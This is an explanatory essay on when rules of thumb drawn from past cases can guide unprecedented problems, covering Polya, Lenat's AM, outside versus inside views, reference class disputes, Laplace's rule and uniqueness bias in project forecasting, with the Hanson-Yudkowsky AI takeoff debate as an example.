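# Whether heuristics built from familiar cases can guide work on genuinely new problems

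## What is a heuristic built from familiar cases, and when is a problem new?

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that suggests what to try or avoid, without guaranteeing success. For example, doctors suspect a common illness before a rare one, and drivers leave the motorway when they hear of an accident ahead. Such rules come from precedent, meaning past cases whose outcomes people have experienced or learned about from others. Anyone who applies such a rule assumes that the next case will resemble the old ones in the ways that matter.

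That assumption is hard to check on a new problem, and people disagree about what to do then. Some trust the record of past cases even when the new case looks special, because people have often been wrong about what makes a case special. Others prefer to reason, even if only roughly, from the causes at work in the case itself. Mathematicians, psychologists, forecasters and computer scientists have all joined this debate, and they do not always mean the same thing by "similar" or "new".

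### Looking for a related problem

The best-known advice on using old cases comes from the mathematician George Polya, whose *How to Solve It* (1945) lists questions for students to ask themselves when stuck. Several lead back to problems the student has already met, such as "Do you know a related problem?" If the student does, the next questions are whether they could use its result or its method.

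Suppose a student who knows how to find the diagonal of a rectangle has to find the diagonal of a box with sides a, b and c for the first time. The student can find the diagonal of the face with sides a and b, which is √(a² + b²). That diagonal and the edge c are the short sides of a right triangle whose long side is the diagonal of the box, so the student can use the same method again to get √(a² + b² + c²).

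Polya could scarcely imagine a problem unrelated to every solved one, and held that such a problem, if it existed, would be insoluble. In practice, he thought, a solver can usually recall too many related problems and has to choose among them. He advised choosing one with the same unknown and as few other differences as possible, because a more closely related problem is more likely to be useful. This is sensible, but the solver still has to judge which problems are more closely related.

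### Compiled hindsight

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted heuristics explicit enough to run on a machine. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1981) complained that Polya's maxims explain a discovery well after the fact but give very little guidance beforehand. For example, "Compose two operations and study the result" is hard to follow because there are far too many pairs of operations to try. Lenat defined a heuristic as a piece of knowledge that can suggest plausible actions or warn against implausible ones. He added that a useful heuristic needs an IF part describing the situation as well as a THEN part describing the action.

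Lenat's program AM, built in the 1970s to explore elementary mathematics, is an unusually clear example of how past cases turn into a rule. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 handwritten heuristics, which it used to define new concepts and look for regularities among them. Of the first 200 concepts it added, 125 were good, meaning that mathematicians already had a name for them and AM had found something nontrivial about them. These discoveries took it as far as prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. But AM was now doing number theory with heuristics made for sets, and only 29 of its next 300 concepts were good. The rest included concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

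An observer reviewing the record noticed that conjectures linking primes with addition had come to nothing and were mostly false. Lenat gave AM a rule based on this and restarted the program. The same 29 good concepts now came with 260 poor ones instead of 271. He also tried a broader rule, which favored conjectures linking a concept to the ones used to define it (so primes with multiplication or division, rather than with addition). That cut the poor concepts to 220 but lost two of the good ones. The share of good concepts rose only from 9% to 11%, so Lenat was extrapolating from very little when he suggested that a few tens of such rules would restore the early success rate. Goldbach's conjecture is also about primes and addition, which shows that a rule can fairly summarize the cases behind it and still steer its user away from something valuable.

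Lenat calls such rules "compiled hindsight", because they would have got us where we are faster if we had had them earlier. This leaves open why hindsight should help with what comes next.

Lenat's answer starts from an imaginary function, Appropriateness(action, situation), that computes a number for how well any action suits any situation. His central assumption is that this number changes continuously and slowly as either the action or the situation changes, and that it does not depend on the date. An action that worked in one situation should therefore still work in a slightly different one, which justifies reasoning by analogy. Changing the action slightly in the same situation should give a result nearly as good, so an approximate answer will often do. Because the date does not matter, it is also useful to remember what would have worked in the past.

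The word "slowly" carries much of the weight. A function can be continuous and still change enormously over a short distance. In notation that Lenat did not use himself, the assumption he needs is something like

|A(a, s′) − A(a, s)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

where A(a, s) is the appropriateness of action a in situation s, d is the distance between the old situation and the new one, and L is a limit on how fast appropriateness can change. Someone relying on precedent needs to have some idea of both d and L, and usually has only a feeling that the two situations are alike.

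Lenat called the assumption a zeroth-order theory and a metaphor, and pointed out that "situations" do not really lie along a well-defined, continuous axis. He defended the weaker claim that, in a complex world where people know a lot but not everything, it is often useful to behave as though the assumption were true. He admitted that this claim is itself a heuristic. His account therefore describes what people rely on when they apply old answers to new cases, but does not prove that those answers carry over.

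### Where the bet fails

Lenat's best illustration is the advice to draw a diagram when guessing whether a mathematical conjecture is true. This works very well in plane geometry. In real analysis, which deals with functions in general, it is misleading because any curve a person sketches will probably be smooth, and the conjecture may cover functions that are not. In logic there is hardly anything to draw, so the advice only wastes a little time.

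Lenat thought most heuristics had a profile of this kind. The rule helps with a certain range of problems, does damage just outside that range, and further out is a rule nobody would think of using. If this is right, the dangerous problems are the ones that look almost familiar. But the curves are sketches, and Lenat had no procedure for measuring them. Their shape also depends on how the problems are ordered.

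Lenat named three conditions that a field must meet to suit heuristics. The first is observability, because people who can't observe what happens can neither form a rule nor find out whether it works. The second is continuity, because a rule may never be valid if the environment changes abruptly from one situation to the next. The third is stability, which means that changes must be slow enough for a rule to be useful before it goes out of date. Stock prices are observable but not stable, and they change so fast that a rule about them may not last long enough to be worth having. The positions of atoms in a flask of gas are just as volatile, and nobody can record them. In 1981 Lenat considered observability the tightest of these limits for a computer program, which had access to everything that happened in mathematics, programming or a game but to very little of what happened in a molecular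 biology laboratory.

When the old rules wear out, new ones have to come from somewhere. Lenat found three sources:

- Specialization narrows an existing rule, often after an exception. Someone who has once caught a falling soldering iron will amend the rule about catching falling objects.
- Generalization stretches a rule or technique beyond the cases that gave rise to it. Mathematicians have guessed the values of some infinite series by pretending that they could differentiate them, and found a proof much easier once they had the guess.
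- Analogy carries a rule from one field to another, or carries over the way in which people found the rule. "Look for examples of a concept before trying to prove theorems about it" is good advice in fields that have little else in common.

Lenat was surprised when experiments with AM and its successor, Eurisko, led him to favor analogy. He found part of the reason when he, Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe arranged AM's heuristics from most general to most specific. Most of the general rules were at least as powerful as the narrower versions beneath them, so the three could replace a hierarchy of 243 rules on twelve levels with one of fewer than fifty rules on four. This result covers only one program's rules in one area of mathematics, and Lenat noted that relating the rules in other ways gave a different picture.

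### Weak and strong methods

The top of Lenat's hierarchy consists of what researchers in artificial intelligence call weak methods, which require very little knowledge of the subject. The distinction between weak and strong methods goes back to Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first problem-solving programs. Generate-and-test, for example, is a weak method that means proposing candidates and checking each one. Hill climbing means taking whatever step improves on the current position. In means-ends analysis, the solver compares the present state with the goal and looks for an action that reduces the difference. These methods apply almost anywhere, but they require a great deal of search. A strong method uses detailed knowledge of one field, such as a chess player's knowledge of attacks on the king's side, and is fast within that field but of no use outside it.

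Newell studied under Polya at Stanford and came away interested in the processes of discovery, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024). Like the weak methods, Polya's questions are meant for any problem. Laird and Newell (1983), in *A Universal Weak Method*, suggested that the weak methods may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems. They proposed a single organization of knowledge from which different weak methods would emerge, depending on the system's knowledge of the task.

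The distinction between strong and weak methods matters because strong methods are the most likely to fail on a new problem. They are fast because they rely on assumptions about the field, which may not hold for the new problem. Weak methods, such as trying things and checking them, assume less and so still work, but they may take more time than anyone has. The main question is whether methods between these two also work on new problems.

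### Two kinds of similarity

What carries over from familiar cases to a new one depends on how they resemble each other. Surface similarity is a resemblance in visible features, like that between a whale and a shark, and need not reflect shared causes. Structural similarity is a resemblance in how parts or causes are related, whatever the things look like. For example, the diagonal of a box is structurally similar to the diagonal of a rectangle because the same right-angle relation holds in both.

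*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives the example of a program for cleaning up chemical spills. It has three rules, one each for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid, and all three say to use lime. When the lime runs out, the obvious repair is to replace "lime" in every rule with "lye", the most closely related chemical. This works for acetic and hydrochloric acid, where the lime was needed only to neutralize the acid, because lye does that too. It fails for sulphuric acid because the lime was also needed to form an insoluble compound that settles out, and the compound that lye forms with sulphuric acid dissolves.

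The three rules look identical as written, and only someone who knows why each one worked can tell which will still work after the substitution. But matching on surface features was right two times out of three, and it took little effort. Lenat acknowledged that the reasons behind rules are hard to get, because experts rarely state them and people working from observed data rarely find them spelled out. People rely on surface features partly because those are what they can see, and in a settled field surface and structure tend to go together often enough to make the habit useful.

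### Three senses of "new"

The word "new" covers at least three situations, and a good deal of disagreement about precedent comes from running them together.

An unsolved problem is one that nobody has answered, though it may be of a well-known kind. A couple planning the seating at their wedding have an unsolved problem. Nobody has seated these hundred people, with their particular feuds, in this room before, but people have made many seating plans, and the usual tricks work.

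An unfamiliar problem is new to the person facing it, though others may have solved ones like it. For example, parents whose first baby will not sleep have never dealt with this before, but many of their neighbors have.

A problem is unprecedented when its outcome depends on causes that were not at work in any past case. A generator is the causal process that produces a set of cases and their outcomes, and the cases people remember are samples of what it does. In an unprecedented problem, some part of the generator is new, so the remembered cases contain no sample of that part's effects. Travelers planning a long journey when passenger flights had just begun faced such a problem, because their knowledge of ships and trains didn't cover how fog affects an airfield.

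Lenat used travel for the same purpose. In the first version of his paper, *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980), he observed that many rules for getting from San Francisco to Bern had been added or revised over a century. In the 1981 version, he singled out the airplane, which invalidated most of the existing rules for long-distance travel and led to many new ones, but strengthened the old rule about being skeptical of printed timetables. Presumably that rule depended only on companies publishing schedules they could not always keep, which airlines also did. So a new cause in one part of a problem invalidates only the precedents that relied on that part.

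This also somewhat weakens Polya's remark that an absolutely new problem would be insoluble. He meant a problem that resembles no solved problem in any respect, but an unprecedented problem may have familiar parts, and weak methods may still make progress on it. A more serious difficulty is that nobody can tell whether a problem is unprecedented just by looking at it. An unsolved problem is easy to recognize because there is no answer to look up, but calling a problem unprecedented is a claim about causes. People can be wrong about causes, and so mistake a familiar problem for an unprecedented one or the reverse.

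### Outside and inside views

Forecasters take the outside view when they predict a case from the outcomes of its reference class, the set of past cases they group it with, and ignore its particulars. Reasoning through the case's own parts and causes is called taking the inside view. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives the example of estimating how long a team will need to design a school curriculum. One can look at the curriculum and the people (the inside view) or ask how long earlier teams took to design similar ones (the outside view). The entry also notes that people use the terms for other contrasts, such as thinking alone versus taking account of other people's opinions.

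The evidence that made the outside view popular comes from research on the planning fallacy. Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave this name to people's confidence that their own project will go to plan, even when they know that most similar projects have run late. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes an experiment in which researchers asked one group of people exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, these people expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, asked only when they would finish, expected to be done four days before. Both groups finished three days before Christmas.

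Detailed planning made the forecasts worse and did not help with the shopping. This is slightly indirect evidence for the outside view, because the second group only planned less and nobody asked them about earlier Christmases. Yudkowsky also describes a more direct study, in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. Asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline, so they knew enough to make an accurate forecast but did not use that knowledge.

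Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied work that mattered more. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honors thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The students' best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days, excluding four who still had not finished when the records stopped two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

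The students' guesses were still useful, because those who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Their inside view put them in roughly the right order but set most of the dates too early. A supervisor who knew the record could have combined the two views by adding three weeks to every estimate, which would have removed most of the average error and kept the ordering.

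Buehler and colleagues suggest that people who know their own record ignore it because planning turns their attention to the future, because it can be hard to say which past projects are similar, and because they explain their failures away. An academic who got nothing done last weekend blames the visiting in-laws and, now that they have left, expects to finish all the work this weekend. In one of their later experiments, the optimistic bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the prediction at hand. In another, people predicting someone else's progress made more use of the past but expected the work to take longer than it did, so the outside view was not exact even on homework. Homework suits the outside view especially well because the student and the habits stay the same from one deadline to the next, which is why Yudkowsky would confine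 the method to new cases that come from "the same barrel" as the old.

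## Why might precedent fail on a problem unlike any solved before?

Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, has no quarrel with predicting a student's next essay from the last few. He objects when people treat such results as a reason to predict everything from past cases. His argument, which he developed in several pieces between 2005 and 2010, goes roughly like this:

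1. Past cases are a good guide to a new case when the same generator, or a very similar one, produces them all.
2. The experiments in which the outside view beat the inside view involved cases of that sort, such as homework and Christmas shopping. They are evidence for the outside view only in such cases.
3. Some problems are unprecedented.
4. An unprecedented problem resembles several groups of past cases in different ways. The groups suggest different forecasts, and nothing in the past cases shows which group is the right one.
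5. People who know something about the causes can sometimes still draw rough conclusions from them, and they can test their disagreements about causes against evidence.
6. On an unprecedented problem it is therefore better to reason from causes, and to draw only loose conclusions where the support is very one-sided.

Few people would dispute that experiments on homework tell us mainly about things like homework. The argument against precedent is easier to attack where it assumes that someone can judge when the causes have really changed, and that rough reasoning about causes will do better than a rough precedent, which may still be better than nothing.

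### Plato takes the outside view

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Outside View's Domain*, presents the dispute as a dialogue. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that opposites come from each other, as sleeping and waking do. If death comes from life, then life must come from death, so the souls of the dead must exist in the underworld. In Yudkowsky's version, Plato makes this argument himself and has read the research on the planning fallacy. Phaecrinon, a skeptic, objects that life and death are different from waking and sleeping. Plato replies that pointing out differences is the inside view, which researchers have shown to be inferior, and compares Phaecrinon to a software manager who expects to finish early because his programmers are better.

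Calling several things "cyclical processes" doesn't mean they are the same kind of thing, and the next thing given that name may behave quite differently. Plato finds it self-evident that life is cyclical, because people grow strong and then weak, like the Sun over the course of a day. Phaecrinon asks why life should be like sleep and not like a candle, which burns down and does not light again the next day.

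Phaecrinon also asks how anything can ever happen for the first time. The Wright brothers' airplane flew after earlier flying machines had failed, and engineers can calculate the properties of a bridge unlike any other before anyone builds it. Plato answers that engineers have a long record of successful calculations, so we have outside-view grounds for trusting their inside view. Without such a record, he says, we should stick to the outside view.

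This is a good answer, and Yudkowsky gives Plato others. One is that a poor estimate may still be the best one available. Someone who has only watched people sleep might as well start from eight hours when guessing how long a cat will sleep. The dialogue ends with Plato answering Phaecrinon's claim that two people who reason about causes can at least argue productively, whereas two people with different analogies can only call each other fools. Plato replies that the two who reason about causes may simply be coming to agree on something false, and that either of the analogies might have been more reliable.

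The dialogue shows that someone can defend an absurd conclusion by appealing to the outside view and dismissing every objection as special pleading. It gives much less reason to think that imagining the causes would work better, and Phaecrinon himself admits that neither method may work on some problems.

### Three kinds of problem

Later that year, Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* (2008) divided problems into three kinds and matched each with a method. The post was part of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly advanced AI might transform the world. The table combines this division with Phaecrinon's signs for recognizing each kind.

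| The problem | How to recognize it | What to use |
|---|---|---|
| People understand the parts precisely, though nobody has built the whole before | Specialists routinely predict results in advance with great precision | The strong inside view, which means calculating the outcome from the parts |
| Many past cases share similar causes, but nobody can calculate the details | People have done the same kind of task many times, and their forecasts are usually too optimistic | The outside view |
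| The causes themselves have changed | People who reason by similarity cannot agree on what is similar to what | The weak inside view, which means thinking through the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions where the support is lopsided |

Support for a conclusion is lopsided when almost everything one knows about the causes points to it. The inside view, which means reasoning from the details of the case, is bad at predicting when someone will finish a textbook, but it is good enough to show that writing one is unlikely to destroy the Earth. Yudkowsky thought he understood intelligence well enough to say that something ought to speed up, but not to say that its doubling time should be cut in half.

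The sign for changed causes is the least reliable of the three, because people may disagree about what a problem resembles when they know little about it or when one comparison suits them better. Two managers could disagree about which earlier office move is most like the next one, even if the next one is an ordinary move.

### When the causes change

A more useful warning sign, according to Yudkowsky, is that someone is extending a pattern past a change in what caused it. He calls this generalizing "a level N feature across a shift in level N − 1 causes."

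Yudkowsky's example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The steadily rising trend line is level N, and level N − 1 includes the engineers who design each generation of chips. Yudkowsky would not have bet against someone in 2008 who extended the line to 2015, because human engineers would still be doing the work. But he objected when the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it well past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. By then, Yudkowsky thought, machines much smarter than people could be designing the chips.

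Every point on the graph came from a period in which the engineers' brains ran at the same speed. Yudkowsky argued that progress should speed up if minds that think a million times faster took over the work. He did not say by how much, and he did not assume that growth would stay exponential, since computing might rise quickly to the limits of physics and then stop. But he said he would be "downright indignant" if such minds made slower progress than human engineers.

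The same graph can therefore be a good precedent for the next seven years but a bad one for the next sixty. A pattern can also break even when its causes stay steady. Yudkowsky points out that real estate prices rose for a long time and then fell without any tremendous change in how the market worked.

Yudkowsky's conclusion about chips is slightly less secure than it looks. Engineers had been using computers to design better computers for decades before 2008. This did not make the doubling faster and faster, as someone reasoning loosely from causes might have expected, because each generation of chips was also harder to design than the last. A millionfold increase in speed is a far bigger change than better design software, so Yudkowsky may still be right. But an argument can seem to favor one side heavily only because the person making it has overlooked a cause that works in the other direction.

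### Competing reference classes

In 2005, on a mailing list about future technology, Yudkowsky and Hanson had already argued about which past cases count. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) said that an outside view needs a reference class obvious enough that one could look up a statistical paper, or ask an expert, and learn how a dozen or so nearly identical attempts turned out. He thought no such class existed for the arrival of advanced AI.

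To get around this, Hanson had suggested that forecasters collect all the events that someone had predicted and described as unlike anything before, and count how many happened. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who chose this class would already have a good idea of how the count would come out. He asked why forecasters shouldn't use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody keeps a list of supposedly unprecedented events, so the collector would have to decide what belonged on it, and would probably remember the examples that suited the conclusion. Hanson answered in the same exchange (2005) that past cases need not be so alike to be useful.

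By 2010 Yudkowsky had a name for this kind of argument, "reference class tennis." *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* gives the example of a dispute over whether self-improving AI will cause a sudden transformation. One participant grouped this idea with beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true. Hanson grouped it with the beginnings of farming and industry, and forecast another jump in the rate of economic growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a reference class, he would choose the origin of life and the appearance of human designers alongside natural selection. From those two cases, he would conclude that people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking far too cautious.

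Whatever happens, one of the three can say afterwards that his comparison was right. If AI changes everything within days, its arrival was like the origin of life. If economic growth accelerates across the world, it was like farming, and if nothing much happens, it was like the Book of Daniel's prophecy of the end of the world. We would learn from the outcome who had guessed correctly, but not much about how to choose a reference class the next time.

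Some disputes of this kind can be settled. A company with records of a thousand software projects can group them by size, department or programming language, then test which grouping best predicts projects it has set aside. Hanson is right that this is an ordinary statistical problem. But the method needs cases to set aside, and the people arguing about self-improving AI had one future event and a few very distant comparisons.

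Claims about causes have an advantage here because they usually imply something that people can check separately. People can investigate which parts of the body a person needs in order to think and what happens to those parts at death, but they can't measure whether life is "more importantly" like sleep than like a candle. This only helps if somebody can check the implication before the forecast is due. When people made forecasts about self-improving AI in 2010, most of the relevant machines did not exist yet.

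### Wicked problems

Decades earlier, the planning theorists Rittel and Webber had made a related claim in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called social problems such as crime and poverty "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems such as those in chess or mathematics. People cannot agree on what a given wicked problem is, and no policy is simply the correct answer to it, because there is no undisputed definition of the public good.

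Rittel and Webber also held that every wicked problem is essentially unique. They argued that however many similarities a current problem shares with an earlier one, there might always be a further difference that matters more than all of them. For example, a city planning a subway may look a lot like San Francisco, but its planners would be unwise to copy San Francisco's solution directly, because its residents may live in different sorts of places and travel to work in different ways.

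Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects go wrong, uses the same example to argue the opposite. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, write that treating a subway as unique because every city is different would be "a recipe for disaster". They note that California has never built a high-speed railway but could learn about costs, schedules and contracts from the dozens built elsewhere.

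Whether two transit projects are alike depends on what one is trying to predict, so people who disagree about it can both be right. The best places for stations depend on where people live and work, which differs from city to city. How far a project will exceed its budget depends partly on planners' over-optimism, which is common to every city.

The mere possibility of a decisive difference is also not enough to rule out precedent. Such a difference is possible even with familiar work like homework, where a student might have broken an arm since the last essay. Setting precedent aside requires some reason to believe that such a difference exists and affects the outcome.

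### What "the same barrel" means mathematically

Statisticians have a precise version of Yudkowsky's barrel. Let X₁ be 1 if the first project ran late and 0 if it did not, let X₂ be the same for the second project, and so on. The sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of the same results has the same probability:

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x_π(1), …, Xₙ = x_π(n)) for every reordering π of the numbers 1 to n.

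A forecaster who treats three projects as exchangeable gives "late, late, on time" the same probability as "late, on time, late". In other words, the forecaster knows nothing that would make one project more likely than another to finish on time.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than the one Yudkowsky mentioned in 2005, when he wanted data close to "independent and identically distributed". If someone draws balls from a barrel without putting them back, each black ball drawn makes the next one slightly less likely to be black, so the draws are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because every order of the same balls is equally likely.

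A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti explains why exchangeability justifies learning from precedent. If an infinite sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is exchangeable, we can treat each outcome as "yes" with the same unknown probability, p, independently of the others. Past cases then help by providing information about p. But the new case must belong to the same exchangeable sequence, and ten past projects may be exchangeable with one another but not with the eleventh.

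Suppose that 9 of 10 past projects ran late, and that the next one is exchangeable with them. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect if every value of p was equally likely before the first project began:

P(next is late) = ∫ p · p⁹(1 − p) dp ÷ ∫ p⁹(1 − p) dp = (1/132) ÷ (1/110) = 10/12 ≈ 0.83

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. In general, after s late projects out of n, the answer is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

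Now suppose there is a probability q that the next project comes from a different generator, about which the forecaster knows nothing. With no cases at all, Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half. The forecast becomes

P(next is late) = (1 − q) · 10/12 + q · 1/2

If q is 50%, this comes to 0.67. The project will probably still be late, but the forecaster should be much less sure.

Collecting more precedents hardly helps. If 90 of 100 past projects had run late, Laplace's rule would give a 0.89 probability of delay for the next project from the old generator, but the overall forecast would rise only to 0.70. Even a forecaster certain that the old generator always produced delays could not go above 0.75. To improve on that, the forecaster has to find out whether the causes have changed, or learn something about what the new causes do.

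Even a little knowledge of the new generator can raise or lower the forecast. If there is good reason to think it makes projects late 90% of the time, the forecast rises to 0.87, above what precedent alone would suggest. Laplace made a similar point about his own rule. After using it to calculate the chance that the Sun would rise the next day, he added that the probability would be far greater for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

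The calculation shows that the dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics is about q. Someone who trusts precedent thinks that q is usually small, or that people's opinions about it are worth very little. The calculation does not settle the dispute, because the 50% is invented and we cannot get a better number from the ten past projects.

### Is anything wholly new?

In the dialogue, Plato argues that even the first Moon rocket, which seems to be a success without precedent, relied on precedent, because its engineers assumed that every screw would behave as screws always had. Phaecrinon agrees and says that nobody claims to produce an inside view out of nothing.

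This concession matters more than Phaecrinon admits. Engineers also rely on precedent, but their precedents concern metal, fuel and gravity, and they have well-tested theories of how these combine. Even Yudkowsky's loose prediction about superhuman chip designers relies on what people have seen of minds and their work. If nothing in a problem were familiar, the weak inside view would have no more evidence to use than the outside view. The disagreement is therefore about where to look for precedents, and Yudkowsky in effect advises looking among a problem's parts and causes when the whole has no good match.

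Flyvbjerg, one of the strongest defenders of the outside view, gives managers similar advice. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, he and his colleagues tell those who can't find a comparable project to break their own into smaller pieces. For example, a team with an unusual software project can still ask other teams how long they took to set up a test environment. The weakness of this method is that the pieces may affect one another. A rocket engineer can calculate many of these effects, but a manager who adds up the times for each piece will miss any delay from fitting them together.

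Whether precedent helps also depends on which question one asks about the rocket. Engineers could calculate the path to the Moon very accurately, but not everything that might break on the way. The first six spacecraft in NASA's Ranger program, which aimed to photograph the Moon, all failed in some way between 1961 and 1964. Anyone who wanted to know whether a new spacecraft would work should have asked how often other new spacecraft had worked. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite the later case of the space shuttle Challenger, in which NASA's managers relied on their own view of the risk and greatly underestimated the chance of an explosion. So Yudkowsky's division applies better to questions than to whole projects, since the same mission can call for calculation to plot its course and precedent to estimate its chance of failure.

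### A method without a track record

By Plato's standard, people should trust the weak inside view only if it has worked before. Yudkowsky himself raised this problem in 2008, when he wondered how each method had fared when one person extended a surface pattern past a change in causes, while another reasoned about the causes and found that they strongly favored a different conclusion. He had trouble thinking of a historical case, but added that "perhaps I only lack history."

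The atomic bomb might be a case where precedent failed. Explosives had become stronger only gradually over the centuries, but physicists who understood nuclear fission expected an enormous jump before anyone had seen one. By 1945, however, they had measured many of the quantities involved, so their final forecast was closer to an engineer's calculation than to a loose conclusion. We also remember the bomb because it worked. A fair test would include all the times clever people saw a change in causes, predicted something dramatic and were wrong, but few people record those failed predictions.

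Even with a better list, the weak inside view would be hard to score. If a forecaster predicts that progress will speed up but gives no date or amount, many years without a speed-up may not prove the prediction wrong. If it does fail, the forecaster can say that the support was never lopsided enough. Phaecrinon concedes that telling which cases are truly lopsided strains anyone's rationality. To test the method properly, forecasters would have to say in advance how lopsided they think the support is and what result would prove them wrong.

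The outside view also lacks evidence on unprecedented problems, since the experiments in its favor studied students, shoppers and other people doing familiar things. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), which quotes Yudkowsky's threefold division, says that what to do in such cases is still debated.

### Can every project manager plead the same exception?

Plato's most practical worry is that managers will all say their own project is a different kind from the past projects it is compared with. Flyvbjerg and colleagues have evidence that many do. They asked the leaders of 219 IT projects in 34 organizations to rate from one to ten how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore difficult to compare with others. In 59 cases, or 27%, the rating was seven or higher.

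The researchers then looked for matches to those 59 projects in a database of 6,219 others, comparing what each project was supposed to do and when it started. In every case, someone in the same organization or industry had already done a similar project. One manager had given a ten to installing a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic. His company had installed the same package at nearly 1,000 other locations, but never in that country. He had mistaken a project that was unfamiliar to him for an unprecedented one.

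If none of 59 such claims was right, Laplace's rule roughly estimates the probability that the next one is right as 1/61, or about 1.6%. Using that as q in the earlier forecast lowers the chance of a delay from 0.833 to 0.828, so a manager who says "this one is different" gives us almost no reason to change the forecast. This calculation favors precedent in one respect, because a project can resemble an earlier one and still depend on some new cause. The figure also applies only to people like these managers. A physicist who says that a new kind of bomb will not behave like the old ones is making a different sort of claim, with different evidence.

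Flyvbjerg and colleagues also found that projects went further over budget when their leaders considered them more unique. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point on the scale went with about five percentage points more overrun, though the true figure could plausibly be from one to nine. They found no link with delays. They conclude that managers who think their project is unique fail to learn from others and so spend more. That is plausible, but the interviews took place after the projects had finished. A manager who has overspent badly has a good reason to remember the project as one of a kind, and the researchers can't easily separate this from the effect they propose.

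According to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the American Planning Association recommended in 2005 that planners compare "non-routine projects such as stadiums, museums, exhibit centers" with the outcomes of similar projects. On this view, planners most need other people's experience when a project is the first of its kind in its town.

Yudkowsky replies, through Phaecrinon, that managers who misuse the exception are fools and nothing can be done about it. His own rules allow a better reply, which is that a manager who wants to set the record aside should have to name the new cause and explain how it affects whatever made earlier projects late. "We have better programmers" fails this test if the earlier delays came from customers who kept changing their minds. Even passing the test doesn't justify an optimistic schedule. The weak inside view yields only loose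 conclusions, so if a project really is unprecedented, nobody can promise to finish it by June.

A Swedish official found a good way to use precedent in 2004, when he had to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power plants and storing the waste. The government needed a figure because the nuclear industry was going to pay into a fund for the work. No other country had carried out such a program, and Flyvbjerg, whom the official asked for help, didn't think he had any useful data. The official suggested starting with Flyvbjerg's figures on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways, and treating them as a minimum because he assumed nuclear plants would be riskier. The industry could start paying that amount, and the government could adjust the payments as it learned more.

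Flyvbjerg and colleagues present this case as a success for the outside view, and the numbers did come from past projects. But the official could use them only because he had also thought about causes. That let him conclude, without any record to show it, that dismantling a reactor is riskier than building a road.

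## What is the case for trusting precedent anyway?

Hanson accepts that new things happen and that old patterns sometimes break. He defends precedent mostly because he thinks that people who set past cases aside usually do so for bad reasons, and that the ideas they use instead have usually been tested even less.

### Everyone's case looks exceptional

Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* quotes Hanson's complaint that people keep taking the inside view even after being warned that the outside view works better. Hanson suspects that they enjoy showing off what they know about the case. They usually justify themselves by explaining why their case is exceptional, as people did when they claimed that the old rules did not apply to internet companies.

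Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo described much the same thing in business in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They wrote that decision makers strongly tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They added, in a passage that Hanson quoted to Yudkowsky in 2005, that deliberately ignoring what makes a problem special can look irresponsible. A manager who tells the board that most mergers disappoint will seem less prepared than one with a detailed plan for this merger.

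If people feel that nearly every case is exceptional, the feeling is very weak evidence that any particular case is. But a claim of novelty can be partly right. The internet did change how people shop, although internet companies still had to earn more than they spent. An investor who dismissed all the talk of a new economy would have avoided some heavy losses but been wrong about how shopping would change.

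### Testing ideas close to home

Hanson's other main argument concerns abstractions, by which he means descriptions that leave out some details to emphasize others. In one of the posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he uses the example of a hammer. Its length and the weight of its head help predict how hard it will hit, but someone hanging it on a wall as decoration cares about its texture and color. A decorator may therefore group a hammer with a mask, while a carpenter would not. Hanson concludes that no feature is "deep" or "surface" in itself, and that the useful question is which abstraction suits the purpose.

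Anyone can invent an abstraction, so Hanson wants people to test new ones where they already know a lot. Companies often ask him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, can forecast the distant future. He says yes, but if they doubt the method, he tells them to test it first on topics that produce many similar forecasts in a short time. Similarly, he says a physicist who proposes a new kind of matter to fill the voids between galaxies should first look for it, or try to make it, nearby.

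Hanson relies on the economics of growth when he thinks about advanced AI because thousands of researchers have spent decades applying its ideas to real economies. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had worked out many of his ideas himself, and few other people had used them. In *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson calls this his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He suggests finding examples and checking which abstract claims apply to them, or applying two related abstractions to the same case to see whether they agree.

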